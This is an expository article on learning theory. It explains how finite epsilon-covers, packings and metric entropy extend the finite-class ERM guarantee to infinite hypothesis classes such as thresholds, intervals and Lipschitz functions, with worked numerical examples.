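# Finite epsilon-covers of infinite hypothesis classes in learning theory

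## The learning problem and the guarantee for finite classes

Statistical learning theory studies mathematically how well a rule chosen from data will perform on new data. An epsilon-cover of an infinite collection of rules is a finite set of rules such that every rule in the collection lies within some small distance ε of a rule in the set. Covers are useful because the simplest guarantees in the subject hold only for finite collections, while most collections that people use are infinite. For instance, the straight lines used to separate two groups of points form an infinite collection, since the slope and intercept can each be any real number. This section starts with the finite guarantee and its proof, because only one step of the proof fails when the collection is infinite.

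### Examples, risk and empirical risk

A learning algorithm receives n examples. In binary classification, each example is a pair (x, y) of an input x and its label y, which is 0 or 1. The standard assumption is that the examples are drawn independently from one fixed distribution, which the algorithm does not know. The algorithm picks a rule from a set H that is chosen before the data arrive. The rules in H are called hypotheses, and H is called the hypothesis class.

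A loss function measures how badly a hypothesis performs on a single example. For classification the usual choice is the zero-one loss, which is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. The risk R(h) is the expected loss of h on a fresh example, so under zero-one loss it is the probability that h mislabels a new input. The empirical risk R̂(h) is the average loss of h on the n examples in the sample. An algorithm can compute R̂(h) but not R(h), so the obvious approach is to return the hypothesis with the lowest empirical risk, which is called empirical risk minimisation (ERM).

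Excess risk, the risk of the chosen hypothesis minus the infimum of the risk over H, measures success. The target excess risk is α, and δ is the allowed probability that a guarantee fails.

Threshold classifiers on [0,1] make a good running example. For each θ in [0,1], the hypothesis h_θ labels an input x with 1 if x < θ and with 0 otherwise. The input might be a battery's remaining charge, and the label might record whether the device shuts down within the hour. A single real number determines each hypothesis, but the class is uncountably infinite.

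The setting is realisable if some hypothesis in the class has risk zero. This holds, for example, when every label agrees with a true cut-off at θ = 0.3. If each label is instead flipped at random with probability 0.1, the best threshold is still 0.3, but its risk is 0.1. An agnostic guarantee assumes nothing about the best error, so it ensures only that the chosen hypothesis will be nearly as good as the best in H.

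*Understanding Machine Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, 2014) uses a rule that memorises the sample to show why a learning algorithm should be restricted to a class. Let the inputs be uniform on [0,1] and let the true label be 1 exactly when x < 1/2. The rule repeats the stored label on any input in the sample and outputs 0 everywhere else. Its empirical risk is zero for every sample, but its risk is 1/2 because a fresh input almost surely differs from all the stored ones. An ERM algorithm whose class contains every such rule may well return one of them.

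### VC dimension

The number of hypotheses is one measure of how flexible a class is. Another is the VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, which can be finite even when the class is infinite. A class shatters a finite set of inputs if, for every way of labelling those inputs with 0s and 1s, some hypothesis in the class produces that labelling. The VC dimension d is the size of the largest set that the class shatters.

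Thresholds have VC dimension 1. They shatter the single point 0.5, since a threshold above it gives the label 1 and a threshold below it gives 0. They cannot shatter two points c₁ < c₂, because every threshold that labels c₂ with 1 also labels c₁ with 1, so none produces the labelling (0, 1). Intervals, which label an input 1 if it lies between two end points a and b, have VC dimension 2. They can produce all four labellings of two points, but they cannot produce (1, 0, 1) on three points in increasing order.

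In both cases d equals the number of parameters, but this does not hold in general. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David also give a class built from the sine function that has one real parameter and infinite VC dimension. For a finite class of N hypotheses, d is at most log₂ N, because shattering d points takes 2^d different hypotheses. But d can be far smaller. For example, a class of a million different thresholds has VC dimension 1.

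Sutherland (2025), in *PAC Learning; No Free Lunch*, proves that for any learning algorithm and any sample size up to d/2, there is a realisable distribution on which the algorithm returns a hypothesis of risk above 1/8 with probability at least 1/7. If d is infinite, no sample size is enough for all distributions.

### One hypothesis, then N of them

Fix a single hypothesis h before looking at the data. Its losses on the n examples are independent numbers between 0 and 1, and their mean is R(h). Hoeffding's inequality bounds the chance that their average lies far from this mean:

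P( |R̂(h) − R(h)| > t ) ≤ 2 exp(−2nt²).

With 1,000 examples, then, the empirical risk of h is off by more than 0.05 with probability at most 0.0135.

The inequality does not apply directly to the hypothesis that ERM returns. As *ERM with Finite Hypothesis Classes* (Sutherland, 2025) points out, that hypothesis depends on the whole sample, so its losses on the examples are no longer independent. The effect can be large. Suppose there are 1,000 hypotheses, each wrong on half of all inputs, whose mistakes are independent of one another. On a sample of ten examples, any one of them makes no mistakes with probability 1/1,024. The chance that at least one of the thousand makes no mistakes is about 62%, and in that case ERM returns a hypothesis with zero training error and a true error of one half.

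The usual remedy is to bound the gap between empirical and true risk for every hypothesis in H at once, so that the bound covers whichever one ERM returns. A class H has the uniform convergence property if, for every accuracy t and every δ, some finite sample size guarantees, for any distribution, that with probability at least 1 − δ, |R̂(h) − R(h)| ≤ t for all h in H simultaneously.

For a finite class the union bound delivers this. The probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. There are N bad events, one for each hypothesis whose empirical risk strays by more than t, and each has probability at most 2 exp(−2nt²). Hence

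P( some h in H has |R̂(h) − R(h)| > t ) ≤ 2N exp(−2nt²).

The right-hand side is at most δ as soon as n ≥ ln(2N/δ)/(2t²).

It remains to pass from accurate estimates to a good choice. Let ĥ be the hypothesis that ERM returns and h* the best in the class, and suppose that every estimate is accurate to within t. Then

R(ĥ) ≤ R̂(ĥ) + t ≤ R̂(h*) + t ≤ R(h*) + 2t.

The middle step holds because ĥ has the lowest empirical risk. The outer steps each cost t: ĥ may look better than it is, and h* may look worse. An excess risk of α therefore requires estimates accurate to α/2, and putting t = α/2 into the sample size gives the finite-class guarantee. With probability at least 1 − δ, ERM has excess risk at most α once

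n ≥ 2 ln(2N/δ)/α².

With α = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, a class of 1,000 hypotheses needs 2,120 examples and a class of 1,000,000 needs 3,501, so a thousandfold increase in class size requires 1,381 more examples. Halving α has a larger effect, since it multiplies the requirement by four. The bound assumes losses between 0 and 1; for losses in [a, b], it is multiplied by (b − a)².

The constant can be improved slightly. The chain of inequalities above requires only that h* not look much worse on the sample than it is, and that none of the N hypotheses look much better than it is. Sutherland therefore counts N + 1 one-sided events instead of 2N, which replaces ln(2N/δ) with ln((N + 1)/δ). For the class of 1,000, this reduces the required sample size from 2,120 to 1,981.

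Realisability, the assumption that some hypothesis has risk zero, reduces the required sample size much more. ERM then returns a hypothesis that makes no mistakes on the sample, so it fails only if that hypothesis is bad, meaning that its risk is above α. Any given bad hypothesis gets all n examples right with probability at most (1 − α)ⁿ ≤ exp(−αn). By the union bound, the probability that at least one bad hypothesis does so is at most N exp(−αn), so n ≥ ln(N/δ)/α examples are enough. At the same α and δ, that is 100 examples for a class of 1,000 and 169 for a class of a million. According to Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, the difference arises because the agnostic proof must estimate every risk to a given accuracy, while the realisable proof need only exclude the event that a bad hypothesis makes no mistakes.

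### Why counting fails for thresholds

For the class of all thresholds, N is infinite, so the bound 2N exp(−2nt²) is infinite for every n. The bound still holds but is useless, because every probability is at most 1.

Dividing δ unequally among the hypotheses extends the argument to countably infinite classes, but not to uncountable ones. Lecture notes from the University of Washington describe this variant, in which each hypothesis receives its own share of the failure probability and the shares add up to at most δ. The thresholds at rational numbers, for example, can be listed, with the first given the share δ/2, the next δ/4, and so on. Hypotheses further down the list get weaker guarantees, but each gets one. If uncountably many thresholds all had positive shares, then for some whole number k infinitely many of the shares would exceed 1/k, since otherwise the thresholds would form a countable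 set. The sum of the shares would then be infinite. All but countably many thresholds must therefore have a share of zero, which gives them no guarantee.

Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David mention a more practical solution. A computer that stores θ as a 64-bit number can represent at most 2⁶⁴ thresholds, so the class is finite. At α = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the guarantee requires 9,611 examples, or 5,174 with 32-bit numbers. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David concede that this dependence on the number format is a deficiency, since the batteries are the same in both cases. The same count gives a very weak guarantee for large models. Sutherland applies it to a 100-megabyte image-recognition network and finds that about 28 billion examples are needed to guarantee an excess risk of 0.2 with a probability of only one half.

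The problem is the union bound, which adds up the probabilities of the bad events as if no two could occur together. For neighbouring thresholds, the bad events nearly always occur together. Suppose the inputs are uniform on [0,1] and the thresholds are θ = 0.500 and θ = 0.501. The two classifiers disagree only on inputs between these values, which make up one in a thousand, so their risks differ by at most 0.001. In a sample of 2,120 examples, only about two will distinguish them. If the empirical risk of one is misleading, the other's almost certainly is too. The union bound still adds both probabilities in full because, in Sutherland's words, it "ignores all structure" in H.

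Thresholds are learnable even though there are infinitely many of them, and the proof does not require counting hypotheses. Alon, Hanneke and colleagues (2026), in *Uniform convergence at optimal rate and scale*, recall the Glivenko–Cantelli theorem of 1933, which states that the fraction of sample points below θ approaches the corresponding probability for all θ simultaneously. For binary classifiers in general, uniform convergence holds exactly when the VC dimension d is finite. The sharp worst-case sample size is of the order (d + ln(1/δ))/α², which does not include the number of hypotheses. In the realisable case, Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David show that ln(2/δ)/α examples suffice for thresholds, or 37 at the values used above.

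With a cover, we can still use the elementary proof, but we apply it to a finite set of representatives instead of the whole class. Sutherland (2024), in *PAC Learning; Infinite H*, explains that this can work because predictors that behave alike have similar risks and similar empirical risks, so a bound on one representative can replace separate bounds on its neighbours.

### Three parts of the total error

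Replacing H by a finite set C of representatives has a price, and it is useful to keep this price apart from the other sources of error. Let C be a finite subset of H and let ĥ now be the hypothesis that ERM returns when it searches C alone. Its risk splits exactly:

For a hypothesis class H with a finite cover C, the risk R(ĥ) of the learned hypothesis ĥ is the sum of the minimum risk over H, the difference between the minimum risks over C and over H, and the difference between the risk of ĥ and the minimum risk over C: R(ĥ) = min over H of R + (min over C of R − min over H of R) + (R(ĥ) − min over C of R).

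The first term is the best error in H, a lower bound for any algorithm that chooses from H. The middle bracket is the approximation error of the cover, the error added by searching only C instead of all of H. The last bracket is the estimation error, which arises because the algorithm evaluates the members of C on a finite sample. The two brackets sum to the excess risk.

In the earlier example with noisy labels, a true cut-off at 0.3 and uniform inputs, suppose C contains only the thresholds 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. The best error in H is 0.1. A threshold at distance s from 0.3 has risk 0.1 + 0.8s, because on inputs between the two it is wrong with probability 0.9, while the best threshold is wrong with probability 0.1. The nearest representative, 0.25, has risk 0.14, so the approximation error is 0.04. If an unlucky sample leads ERM to choose 0.5, whose risk is 0.26, the estimation error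 is 0.12. The finite-class guarantee applies to C with N = 5, and 1,060 examples keep the estimation error below 0.1 with probability at least 95%, but the approximation error stays at 0.04 however many examples are used.

The terminology varies. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David use "approximation error" for the lowest error in H, which is the leading term of the split. Sutherland (2025), in *Statistical Learning Theory*, uses it for the lowest error in H minus the Bayes error, the lowest error any rule could achieve, and also measures "excess error" from the Bayes error. Neither version of approximation error depends on a cover, and the approximation error of the cover can be zero when both are large.

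A finer set of representatives makes the middle bracket smaller and N larger. Doubling the number of evenly spaced thresholds roughly halves the worst-case distance from the best threshold to its nearest representative, but at α = 0.1 it adds only about 139 examples to the requirement, regardless of how many thresholds there were before.

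## What an epsilon-cover is

### A distance between hypotheses

Every number in [0,1] lies within 0.125 of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, so these five thresholds can represent all the others. This measures closeness by the parameter θ, which works for thresholds but not in general, since in many classes very different parameters produce the same labels. The definition of a cover therefore uses a distance ρ(h, g) between the hypotheses themselves. The distance must be symmetric and nonnegative, with ρ(h, h) = 0, and satisfy the triangle inequality ρ(h, f) ≤ ρ(h, g) + ρ(g, f). Two different hypotheses may be at distance zero, so ρ is a pseudometric (sometimes called a "semi-metric").

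For classifiers the usual choice is the disagreement distance, the probability that two classifiers give a random input different labels:

ρ(h, g) = P( h(x) ≠ g(x) ).

Kulkarni (1989), in *On Metric Entropy, Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension, and Learnability for a Class of Distributions*, checks the triangle inequality. If h and f label x differently, then g must differ from at least one of them at x, so the probability that h and f disagree is at most the probability that h and g disagree plus the probability that g and f disagree.

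When the inputs are uniform on [0,1], the distance between the thresholds θ and θ′ is |θ − θ′|. If no battery reports a charge between 0.3 and 0.4, however, the thresholds 0.3 and 0.4 almost surely agree on an input's label, so the distance between them is zero.

### Covers, packings and metric entropy

Let H be a hypothesis class with a distance ρ, and let ε > 0. An epsilon-cover of H is a set C such that every h in H has some c in C with ρ(h, c) ≤ ε. The covering number N(ε) is the size of the smallest epsilon-cover, and it is infinite if no finite one exists. Its logarithm is the metric entropy, which is measured in bits when the base is 2. For example, two people who have agreed on a cover with 1,024 members can describe any hypothesis in H to each other in ten bits, up to an error of ε. Statisticians mostly use the natural logarithm, which is also how the number of hypotheses appears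 in the finite-class guarantee.

Andrey Kolmogorov introduced the quantity in 1956 under the name ε-entropy, with information theory in mind, according to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics. Kolmogorov and Tikhomirov's 84-page *ε-entropy and ε-capacity of sets in function spaces* (1959) then treated it at length. Kolmogorov originally used it to study whether functions of three or more variables can be built by composing functions of fewer variables, a question connected with Hilbert's thirteenth problem. *Metric entropy of the space of holomorphic functions* (2026) describes how Vitushkin proved that some smooth functions cannot be built from smooth functions of fewer variables, and how Kolmogorov simplified part of the proof by estimating the ε-entropy of the function classes involved. In learning theory, Benedek and Itai arrived at the same idea in 1988 and called it a "finite cover"; Kulkarni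 pointed out that their condition was finite metric entropy.

The "ε-capacity" in Kolmogorov and Tikhomirov's title is the logarithm of a second count. A packing of radius ε is a set of hypotheses in H that are pairwise more than ε apart, and the packing number M(ε) is the size of the largest one. The two counts bound each other:

M(2ε) ≤ N(ε) ≤ M(ε).

Balakrishnan and Xu (2020) prove both inequalities in *Advanced Statistical Theory I*. The right-hand inequality is trivial if M(ε) is infinite. If M(ε) is finite, take a packing with M(ε) members. Every h in H lies within ε of some member, because otherwise adding h would give a larger packing. The packing is therefore a cover, so the smallest cover has at most M(ε) members.

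For the left-hand inequality, take any packing of radius 2ε and any cover of radius ε, and assign to each member of the packing a member of the cover within ε of it. If two packing members h and g were assigned the same cover member c, the triangle inequality would give ρ(h, g) ≤ ρ(h, c) + ρ(c, g) ≤ 2ε, which contradicts the definition of the packing. So the cover has at least as many members as the packing.

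The right-hand half gives a way to build a cover by repeatedly adding any hypothesis that is more than ε from all those already chosen, until none is left. The left-hand half means that finding a single large packing is enough to prove that no small cover exists, without checking every possible small set.

For example, for thresholds under uniform inputs with ε = 0.05, the ten thresholds 0.05, 0.15, …, 0.95 form a cover, since each covers an interval of length 0.1. Nine are not enough, because the ten thresholds 0, 0.11, 0.22, …, 0.99 are pairwise more than 0.1 apart, so no threshold is within 0.05 of two of them. Hence N(0.05) = 10. At most twenty thresholds fit into [0,1] at spacings of more than 0.05, so the chain of inequalities is 10 ≤ 10 ≤ 20.

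The inequality in the definition of a packing must be strict. If members could be exactly 0.1 apart, the eleven thresholds 0, 0.1, …, 1 would form a packing, and the left-hand inequality would fail. Definitions of a cover also vary slightly. Kulkarni requires a distance strictly below ε, which increases the size of the smallest cover for thresholds from 10 to 11.

### Which distance to use

When hypotheses output real numbers instead of labels, there are several natural distances between them. The average absolute distance between f and g is E|f(x) − g(x)|, where the expectation is over a random input. The root-mean-square distance is √(E[(f(x) − g(x))²]). The sup distance is the supremum of |f(x) − g(x)| over all inputs, however unlikely. Each has a sample version, which takes the average or supremum over the n inputs in a sample instead.

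For classifiers with outputs 0 and 1, the average absolute distance is the disagreement distance, and the root-mean-square distance is its square root. The sup distance between two classifiers that differ anywhere is 1. The choice of distance greatly affects the size of a cover, even for a class as simple as thresholds. The table uses uniform inputs, a radius of 0.05 and a sample of 100 distinct inputs.

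| Distance | Two thresholds a gap s apart | Smallest cover |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement, or average absolute | s | 10 |
| Squared | √s | 200 |
| Largest difference over all inputs | 1 | infinite |
| Average absolute on the sample | share of the sample between them | 10 |
| Largest difference on the sample | 1 if a sample point lies between them, otherwise 0 | 101 |

The last entry is 101 because thresholds can label 100 distinct points in only 101 ways, according to how many points lie below θ.

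For any pair of functions these distances come in a fixed order:

E|f − g| ≤ √E(f − g)² ≤ sup |f − g|.

If f is 1 on a set of probability 0.01 and 0 elsewhere, and g is 0 everywhere, the average absolute, squared and sup distances between them are 0.01, 0.1 and 1. These distances never decrease in this order, so a sup cover of radius ε is also a cover of radius ε in the squared distance, and a squared cover is also one in the average absolute distance. The converse fails, but for functions with values in [0,1], a cover of radius ε² in the average absolute distance is a cover of radius ε in the squared distance, because (f − g)² ≤ |f − g|. The 200 in the table is therefore the number of thresholds needed at a disagreement radius of 0.0025, which is 0.05².

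The same order holds on a sample. A sup cover over all inputs is also a cover on every sample, but a cover under the input distribution may not be. The thresholds 0.500 and 0.501 are 0.001 apart under uniform inputs, but if one input in a sample of ten falls between them, their distance on that sample is 0.1. Kakade's *Uniform and Empirical Covering Numbers* therefore also defines a worst-case version, the largest covering number over all samples of n inputs. For thresholds, with distance measured as the largest difference on the sample, this number is n + 1 at any radius below 1/2.

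A cover under a stronger distance gives a stronger guarantee about each hypothesis, but it is also larger. For classification under zero-one loss, the disagreement between two hypotheses already bounds the difference in their risks.

The input distribution can matter even more than the formula. Kulkarni considers the class of all non-empty finite subsets of [0,1] plus the whole interval, where each hypothesis labels the inputs in its set 1. If the inputs are uniform on [0,1], every finite set has probability zero, so all the finite sets are at distance zero from one another. Any one finite set and the whole interval then form a two-member cover at every radius below 1. If the inputs are instead uniform on 20 fixed points, the class produces all 2²⁰ labellings of those points, and any two different labellings disagree with probability at least 1/20. The smallest cover at any radius below 0.05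 therefore has 1,048,576 members.

### Covers inside and outside the class

A cover C of H is internal if its members must belong to H, and external if they may come from a larger space of functions. From here on, covers are internal unless stated otherwise, and N(ε) is the size of the smallest internal ε-cover. *Rademacher Meets Colors* (2025) also uses internal covers, whereas Kolmogorov's definition allowed members from anywhere in the surrounding space. Kolmogorov also defined a covering number that does not depend on the surrounding space. It is the smallest number of subsets of H, each of diameter at most 2ε, whose union is H.

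An external cover can be smaller than an internal one. Let H contain just the thresholds 0.4 and 0.5. At ε = 0.05, an internal cover needs both, but the threshold 0.45, which lies outside H, is an external cover by itself. Removing hypotheses from a class can also increase its internal covering number. The class of all thresholds from 0.4 to 0.5 has internal covering number 1 because it contains 0.45, but removing everything except the two endpoints raises that number to 2.

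The difference never amounts to more than a factor of two in the radius. Write N_ext(ε) for the size of the smallest external cover. The proof that M(2ε) ≤ N(ε) did not use the fact that the members of the cover lie in H, so M(2ε) ≤ N_ext(ε) holds as well. Mathlib's *Covering numbers*, part of a library of mathematics that the proof assistant Lean has checked by computer, includes this inequality. With ε/2 in place of ε, it gives

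N_ext(ε) ≤ N(ε) ≤ M(ε) ≤ N_ext(ε/2).

An external cover of radius ε/2 becomes an internal cover of radius ε if we replace each outside representative with any hypothesis in H within ε/2 of it and drop those that have none. A subset A of B can have a larger internal covering number than B at the same radius, but the covering number of A at radius ε is at most that of B at radius ε/2. *Formalization of Brownian motion in Lean* (2025) uses this inequality to bound the covering numbers of subsets.

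An algorithm that searches an external cover may return a hypothesis outside H, which cannot happen with an internal cover. In Kakade's definition of a cover on a sample, the representatives are vectors of n numbers, one for each input, and H may contain no function that takes those values.

### Counting covers: intervals, parameters and functions

Rounding both end points of each interval gives a finite cover of the class of intervals. Suppose inputs are uniform, ε = 0.05, and each end point is rounded to the nearest of the twenty values 0.025, 0.075, …, 0.975. Each end point then moves by at most 0.025. The original and rounded intervals disagree only on inputs between an old end point and its new position, so their distance is at most 0.05. There are 20 × 21/2 = 210 ways to choose a left end point and a right end point that is no smaller, so N(0.05) ≤ 210.

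Twenty of the 210 intervals have equal end points, so an input falls in each of them with probability zero. One of them can replace all 20, which reduces the count to 191.

Any 0.05-cover of this class has at least 91 members. Each interval corresponds to a point (a, b) in a triangle of area 1/2, and the intervals longer than 0.05 fill an area of 0.95²/2, or about 0.451. If such an interval is within 0.05 of a representative, the two overlap, and their distance is the sum of the two endpoint shifts. The long intervals that one representative covers therefore lie in a diamond of area 0.005, and 0.451/0.005 is just over 90.

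Reducing ε from 0.05 to 0.005 raises the number of representatives that thresholds need from 10 to 100. For intervals, the number given by the rounding construction rises from 210 to 20,100. The number grows in proportion to 1/ε with one parameter and roughly in proportion to 1/ε² with two.

The same pattern holds for any number p of parameters. Let the parameter vectors fill a ball of radius B in p dimensions, with the ordinary Euclidean distance between vectors. Chen and Wang (2022), in *Random Process and Metric Entropy*, give bounds for the unit ball, which after rescaling become

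(B/ε)^p ≤ N(ε) ≤ (1 + 2B/ε)^p.

Both bounds follow from comparing volumes. For the lower bound, the balls of radius ε around the representatives must together cover the whole ball of radius B, and each has (ε/B)^p times its volume, so a cover needs at least (B/ε)^p representatives. The upper bound uses a largest packing of radius ε, with a ball of radius ε/2 around each member. These small balls do not overlap, because their centres are more than ε apart, and they all fit inside a ball of radius B + ε/2. Their number, M(ε), is therefore at most ((B + ε/2)/(ε/2))^p = (1 + 2B/ε)^p. Since N(ε) ≤ M(ε), the same bound holds for N(ε).

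With ten parameters, B = 1 and ε = 0.05, the bounds are about 10¹³ and 1.3 × 10¹⁶. They differ by a factor of 1,300, but the required sample size depends on each bound only through its natural logarithm, and the logarithms are 30.0 and 37.1.

This bound is for distances between parameter vectors, and it applies to hypotheses only if a small change in the parameters makes a small change in the outputs. For the linear predictor that maps x to w·x, with inputs of length at most 1, the outputs of w and v differ by at most the distance between w and v, so a cover of the parameters is also a sup cover of the predictors with the same radius. This is not guaranteed for a linear classifier that outputs only the sign of w·x, because near w = 0 a tiny change in w can reverse every label.

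Metric entropy depends on the shape of the parameter set as well as its dimension. Chen and Wang show that if the absolute values of the p parameters add up to at most 1, the metric entropy is at most a constant times (ln p)/ε². For a million parameters and ε = 0.05, this bound is about 5,500 times the constant, whereas the full unit ball has a metric entropy of at least 2.99 million.

Some classes have no fixed number of parameters. One example is the class of functions f on [0,1] with f(0) = 0 that are Lipschitz with constant L, which means that |f(x) − f(y)| ≤ L|x − y| for all x and y. Balakrishnan and Xu show that the metric entropy of this class in the sup distance is of order L/ε. Without the condition f(0) = 0, the class would contain every constant function and so would have no finite cover.

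We can use zigzag functions to show that the count is nearly exact. We divide [0,1] into k equal pieces and take the functions that start at 0 and, on each piece, either rise or fall with slope L. There are 2^k of them. Any two agree up to the first piece on which one rises and the other falls, and at the end of that piece they are 2L/k apart. If k < L/ε, this distance is more than 2ε, so the zigzags form a packing of radius 2ε and N(ε) ≥ 2^k. For L = 1 and ε = 0.05 we can take k = 19, so a cover needs at least 524,288 representatives.

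With k = 20, the zigzags themselves form a cover. For any f in the class, we can build a zigzag that stays within 0.05 of f. On each piece, the zigzag rises by 0.05 if f at the end of the piece is at or above the zigzag's height at the start of the piece, and falls by 0.05 otherwise. If the zigzag is within 0.05 of f at the start of a piece, then f at the end is within 0.10 of the zigzag's height at the start, so the step leaves a gap of at most 0.05. Within a piece, the gap cannot exceed the larger of its values at the two ends, because the zigzag moves at the steepest slope f is allowed, so f minus the zigzag only rises or only falls. Therefore 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 functions suffice, and the metric entropy lies between 19 and 20 bits.

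At ε = 0.005, a cover of the thresholds takes 6.6 bits, the cover of the intervals 14.3 bits, and a cover of the Lipschitz functions at least 199 bits. As ε shrinks, the metric entropy of Lipschitz functions grows faster when there are more input variables. On a cube with q input variables, it is of the order (L/ε)^q. *Operator Learning of Lipschitz Operators* (2024) shows more generally that on any compact metric space, the 1-Lipschitz functions have exponentially larger entropy than the space itself. Roughly, a function can move up or down independently near each point of a packing of the inputs, so a packing of n points gives at least 2^n functions.

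### A class with no finite cover

A class whose covering number is finite at every radius is called totally bounded. The class of all measurable subsets of [0,1], again under uniform inputs and the disagreement distance, is not. Kulkarni's proof uses the sets

A_k = { x : the k-th binary digit of x is 1 }.

The set A₁ is the upper half of the interval, A₂ consists of the second and fourth quarters, and so on. The binary digits of a uniform random number are independent fair coin tosses, so the jth and kth digits differ with probability 1/2 whenever j ≠ k. The hypotheses A₁, A₂, … are therefore pairwise exactly 1/2 apart and form an infinite packing of any radius below 1/2. Since M(2ε) ≤ N(ε), no finite cover exists for any ε below 1/4.

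The class has no finite cover at any radius below 1/2. A fixed measurable set can be approximated as closely as we like by a set that depends on only finitely many digits. Later digits are independent of those, so the distance from the fixed set to A_k tends to 1/2 as k grows. For any ε < 1/2 and any finite collection of representatives, every representative is therefore further than ε from A_k once k is large enough. At ε = 1/2, two representatives suffice, the empty set and the whole interval, because either a set or its complement has probability at most 1/2.

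### Two neighbouring notions: ε-nets and brackets

The phrase "ε-net" has two meanings. Chen and Wang, like many probabilists, use it for an epsilon-cover. The meaning in computational geometry goes back to Haussler and Welzl's *ɛ-nets and simplex range queries* (1987). Given a finite set A of points and a family of ranges, such as all intervals or all half-planes, an ε-net is a subset of A that contains at least one point from every range that holds at least a fraction ε of A.

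For 100 evenly spaced points on a line, with intervals as the ranges and ε = 0.05, the 5th, 10th, …, 100th points form an ε-net, because every interval that holds at least five of the 100 points contains one of these twenty. This net is a set of inputs, whereas a cover is a set of hypotheses, in this case up to 210 intervals. Haussler and Welzl proved that a small net always exists when the ranges have finite VC dimension d, as *A non linear lower bound for planar epsilon nets* recalls, and their bound on its size depends on d and ε but not on the number of points.

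An ε-net can be used to build an ε-cover when the ranges are the regions where two hypotheses disagree. Two hypotheses that agree on every point of the net must then disagree on less than a fraction ε of A, so choosing one hypothesis for each labelling of the net gives a cover.

A bracket is closer to a cover, since it also groups similar hypotheses. It is a pair of functions l ≤ u, and it contains every h with l(x) ≤ h(x) ≤ u(x) at all inputs x. Its width is the average of u − l. For thresholds under uniform inputs, h₀ and h₀.₀₅ form a bracket of width 0.05 that contains every threshold from 0 to 0.05, and twenty such brackets contain the whole class. Any two hypotheses in the same bracket are at most its width apart on average, so choosing one from each bracket gives a cover.

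A class with a finite cover does not always have finitely many brackets that contain it. Kulkarni's class of finite sets has a cover with two members, but finitely many brackets of width below 1 cannot contain it. If a bracket contains a finite set, l is at most zero at almost every input, so the average of u is below 1 and u is below 1 at some input. Taking one such input from each of these brackets gives a finite set that lies in none of them, because each u is below 1 at one of its points. A cover in the average distance can miss differences on sets of probability zero, but a bracket bounds h at every input, so on any sample the average of h lies between the averages of l and u.

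A sup cover is stronger still. Kakade notes that a sup cover of radius ε gives brackets of width 2ε, one from g − ε to g + ε for each representative g. The converse fails for thresholds, where twenty brackets of width 0.05 suffice but no finite sup cover exists at any radius below 1.

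## Why the best hypothesis in the cover is almost as good as the best in the class

Searching a finite cover C instead of the whole class H adds an approximation error equal to the least risk in C minus the least risk in H. This error is at most ε whenever the distance between any two hypotheses bounds the difference between their risks. The proof is short, and most of the difficulty is in checking this condition, which holds for some pairings of loss and distance and fails badly for others.

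### The approximation lemma

The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Covering: every h in H has a representative g in C with ρ(h, g) ≤ ε.
2. Distance-error bound: any two hypotheses h and g satisfy |R(h) − R(g)| ≤ ρ(h, g).
3. Conclusion: the least risk in C is at most the least risk in H plus ε.

Let h* be the best hypothesis in H. Some g in C lies within ε of h*, so R(g) ≤ R(h*) + ε by the distance-error bound. The best member of C has risk no higher than R(g), so its risk is also at most R(h*) + ε. The best member of C need not be g, since a member farther from h* may have a lower risk.

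The proof assumes that H has a best member, which is not always true. Suppose H contains every threshold except 0.3, the true cut-off is 0.3, and the inputs are uniform. Thresholds in H can have risk arbitrarily close to zero, but none has risk zero. To handle such cases, let r be the infimum of the risk over H, and for each positive integer k pick a hypothesis with risk at most r + 1/k. Its representative in C has risk at most r + 1/k + ε. Since C is finite, one of its members has the least risk in C. That risk is at most r + 1/k + ε for every k, so it is at most r + ε. Hopkins, Kane and colleagues (2024), in *Realizable Learning is All You Need*, assume a best hypothesis for simplicity and remark that their arguments hardly change without one.

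The members of an internal cover belong to H, so none has a risk below r, and the gap lies between 0 and ε. With an external cover the gap can be negative. Let H again contain only the thresholds 0.4 and 0.5, with 0.45 as the external cover at ε = 0.05. If the true cut-off is 0.45, both members of H have risk 0.05 and the representative has risk 0, so the gap is −0.05. The gap can fall below −ε only if C contains hypotheses further than ε from everything in H. For example, adding the threshold 0.9 to this cover produces a gap of −0.4 when the true cut-off is 0.9. Hopkins and colleagues exclude such distant hypotheses when they replace a class with a discretised version, by requiring every member of the new class to be close to some member of the old one.

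### Classification error and disagreement

For classifiers, the disagreement distance satisfies the distance-error bound under every distribution of examples. Suppose h mislabels the example (x, y). Either g mislabels it as well, or g labels it correctly and so disagrees with h at x. The probability that h errs is therefore at most the probability that g errs plus the probability that the two disagree:

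R(h) ≤ R(g) + P( h(x) ≠ g(x) ).

Exchanging h and g gives the other direction.

This proof does not depend on where the labels come from. They may be random or follow a rule that no member of H resembles, so the lemma holds in the agnostic setting. Because the disagreement distance depends only on the inputs, one cover serves every possible target as long as the input distribution stays the same, as Alon, Bassily and Moran (2019) point out in *Limits of Private Learning with Access to Public Data*.

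With two labels, the difference in risk has an exact formula. Wherever h and g disagree, exactly one of them is right. If q is the probability that h is the right one, given that they disagree, then

R(h) − R(g) = (1 − 2q) ρ(h, g).

The risks of two hypotheses differ by the full distance between them only if the same hypothesis is right almost everywhere they disagree. If each is right half the time when they disagree, their risks are equal, however far apart the hypotheses are.

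### How tight the bound is

For thresholds under uniform inputs, the gap between the best risk in the cover and the best in the class can be exactly ε. At ε = 0.05 the cover consists of the thresholds 0.05, 0.15, …, 0.95. Suppose the labels are clean and the true cut-off is 0.3, midway between 0.25 and 0.35. Then h₀.₃ has risk 0, while its two neighbours in the cover each err on 5% of inputs and every other member errs on more.

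If each label is flipped with probability η < 1/2, the threshold 0.25 is correct on inputs between 0.25 and 0.3 only when the label has been flipped, so q = η and the gap is (1 − 2η)ε. With η = 0.1, the gap is 0.04, the same as for the five-member grid earlier. At η = 1/2, the labels are coin tosses, so every classifier has risk 1/2 and the gap is 0.

A calculation by Alon and colleagues explains the factor. They draw a fraction p of the examples from the original distribution and give the rest coin-toss labels. Every hypothesis h then has risk pR(h) + (1 − p)/2, so all differences in risk shrink by the factor p. Flipping a label with probability η has the same effect as replacing it with a coin toss with probability 2η, so here p = 1 − 2η. The shrinking makes a coarse cover less harmful, but it also makes good and bad hypotheses harder to tell apart. An excess risk of α on the mixture corresponds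 to α/p on the original distribution.

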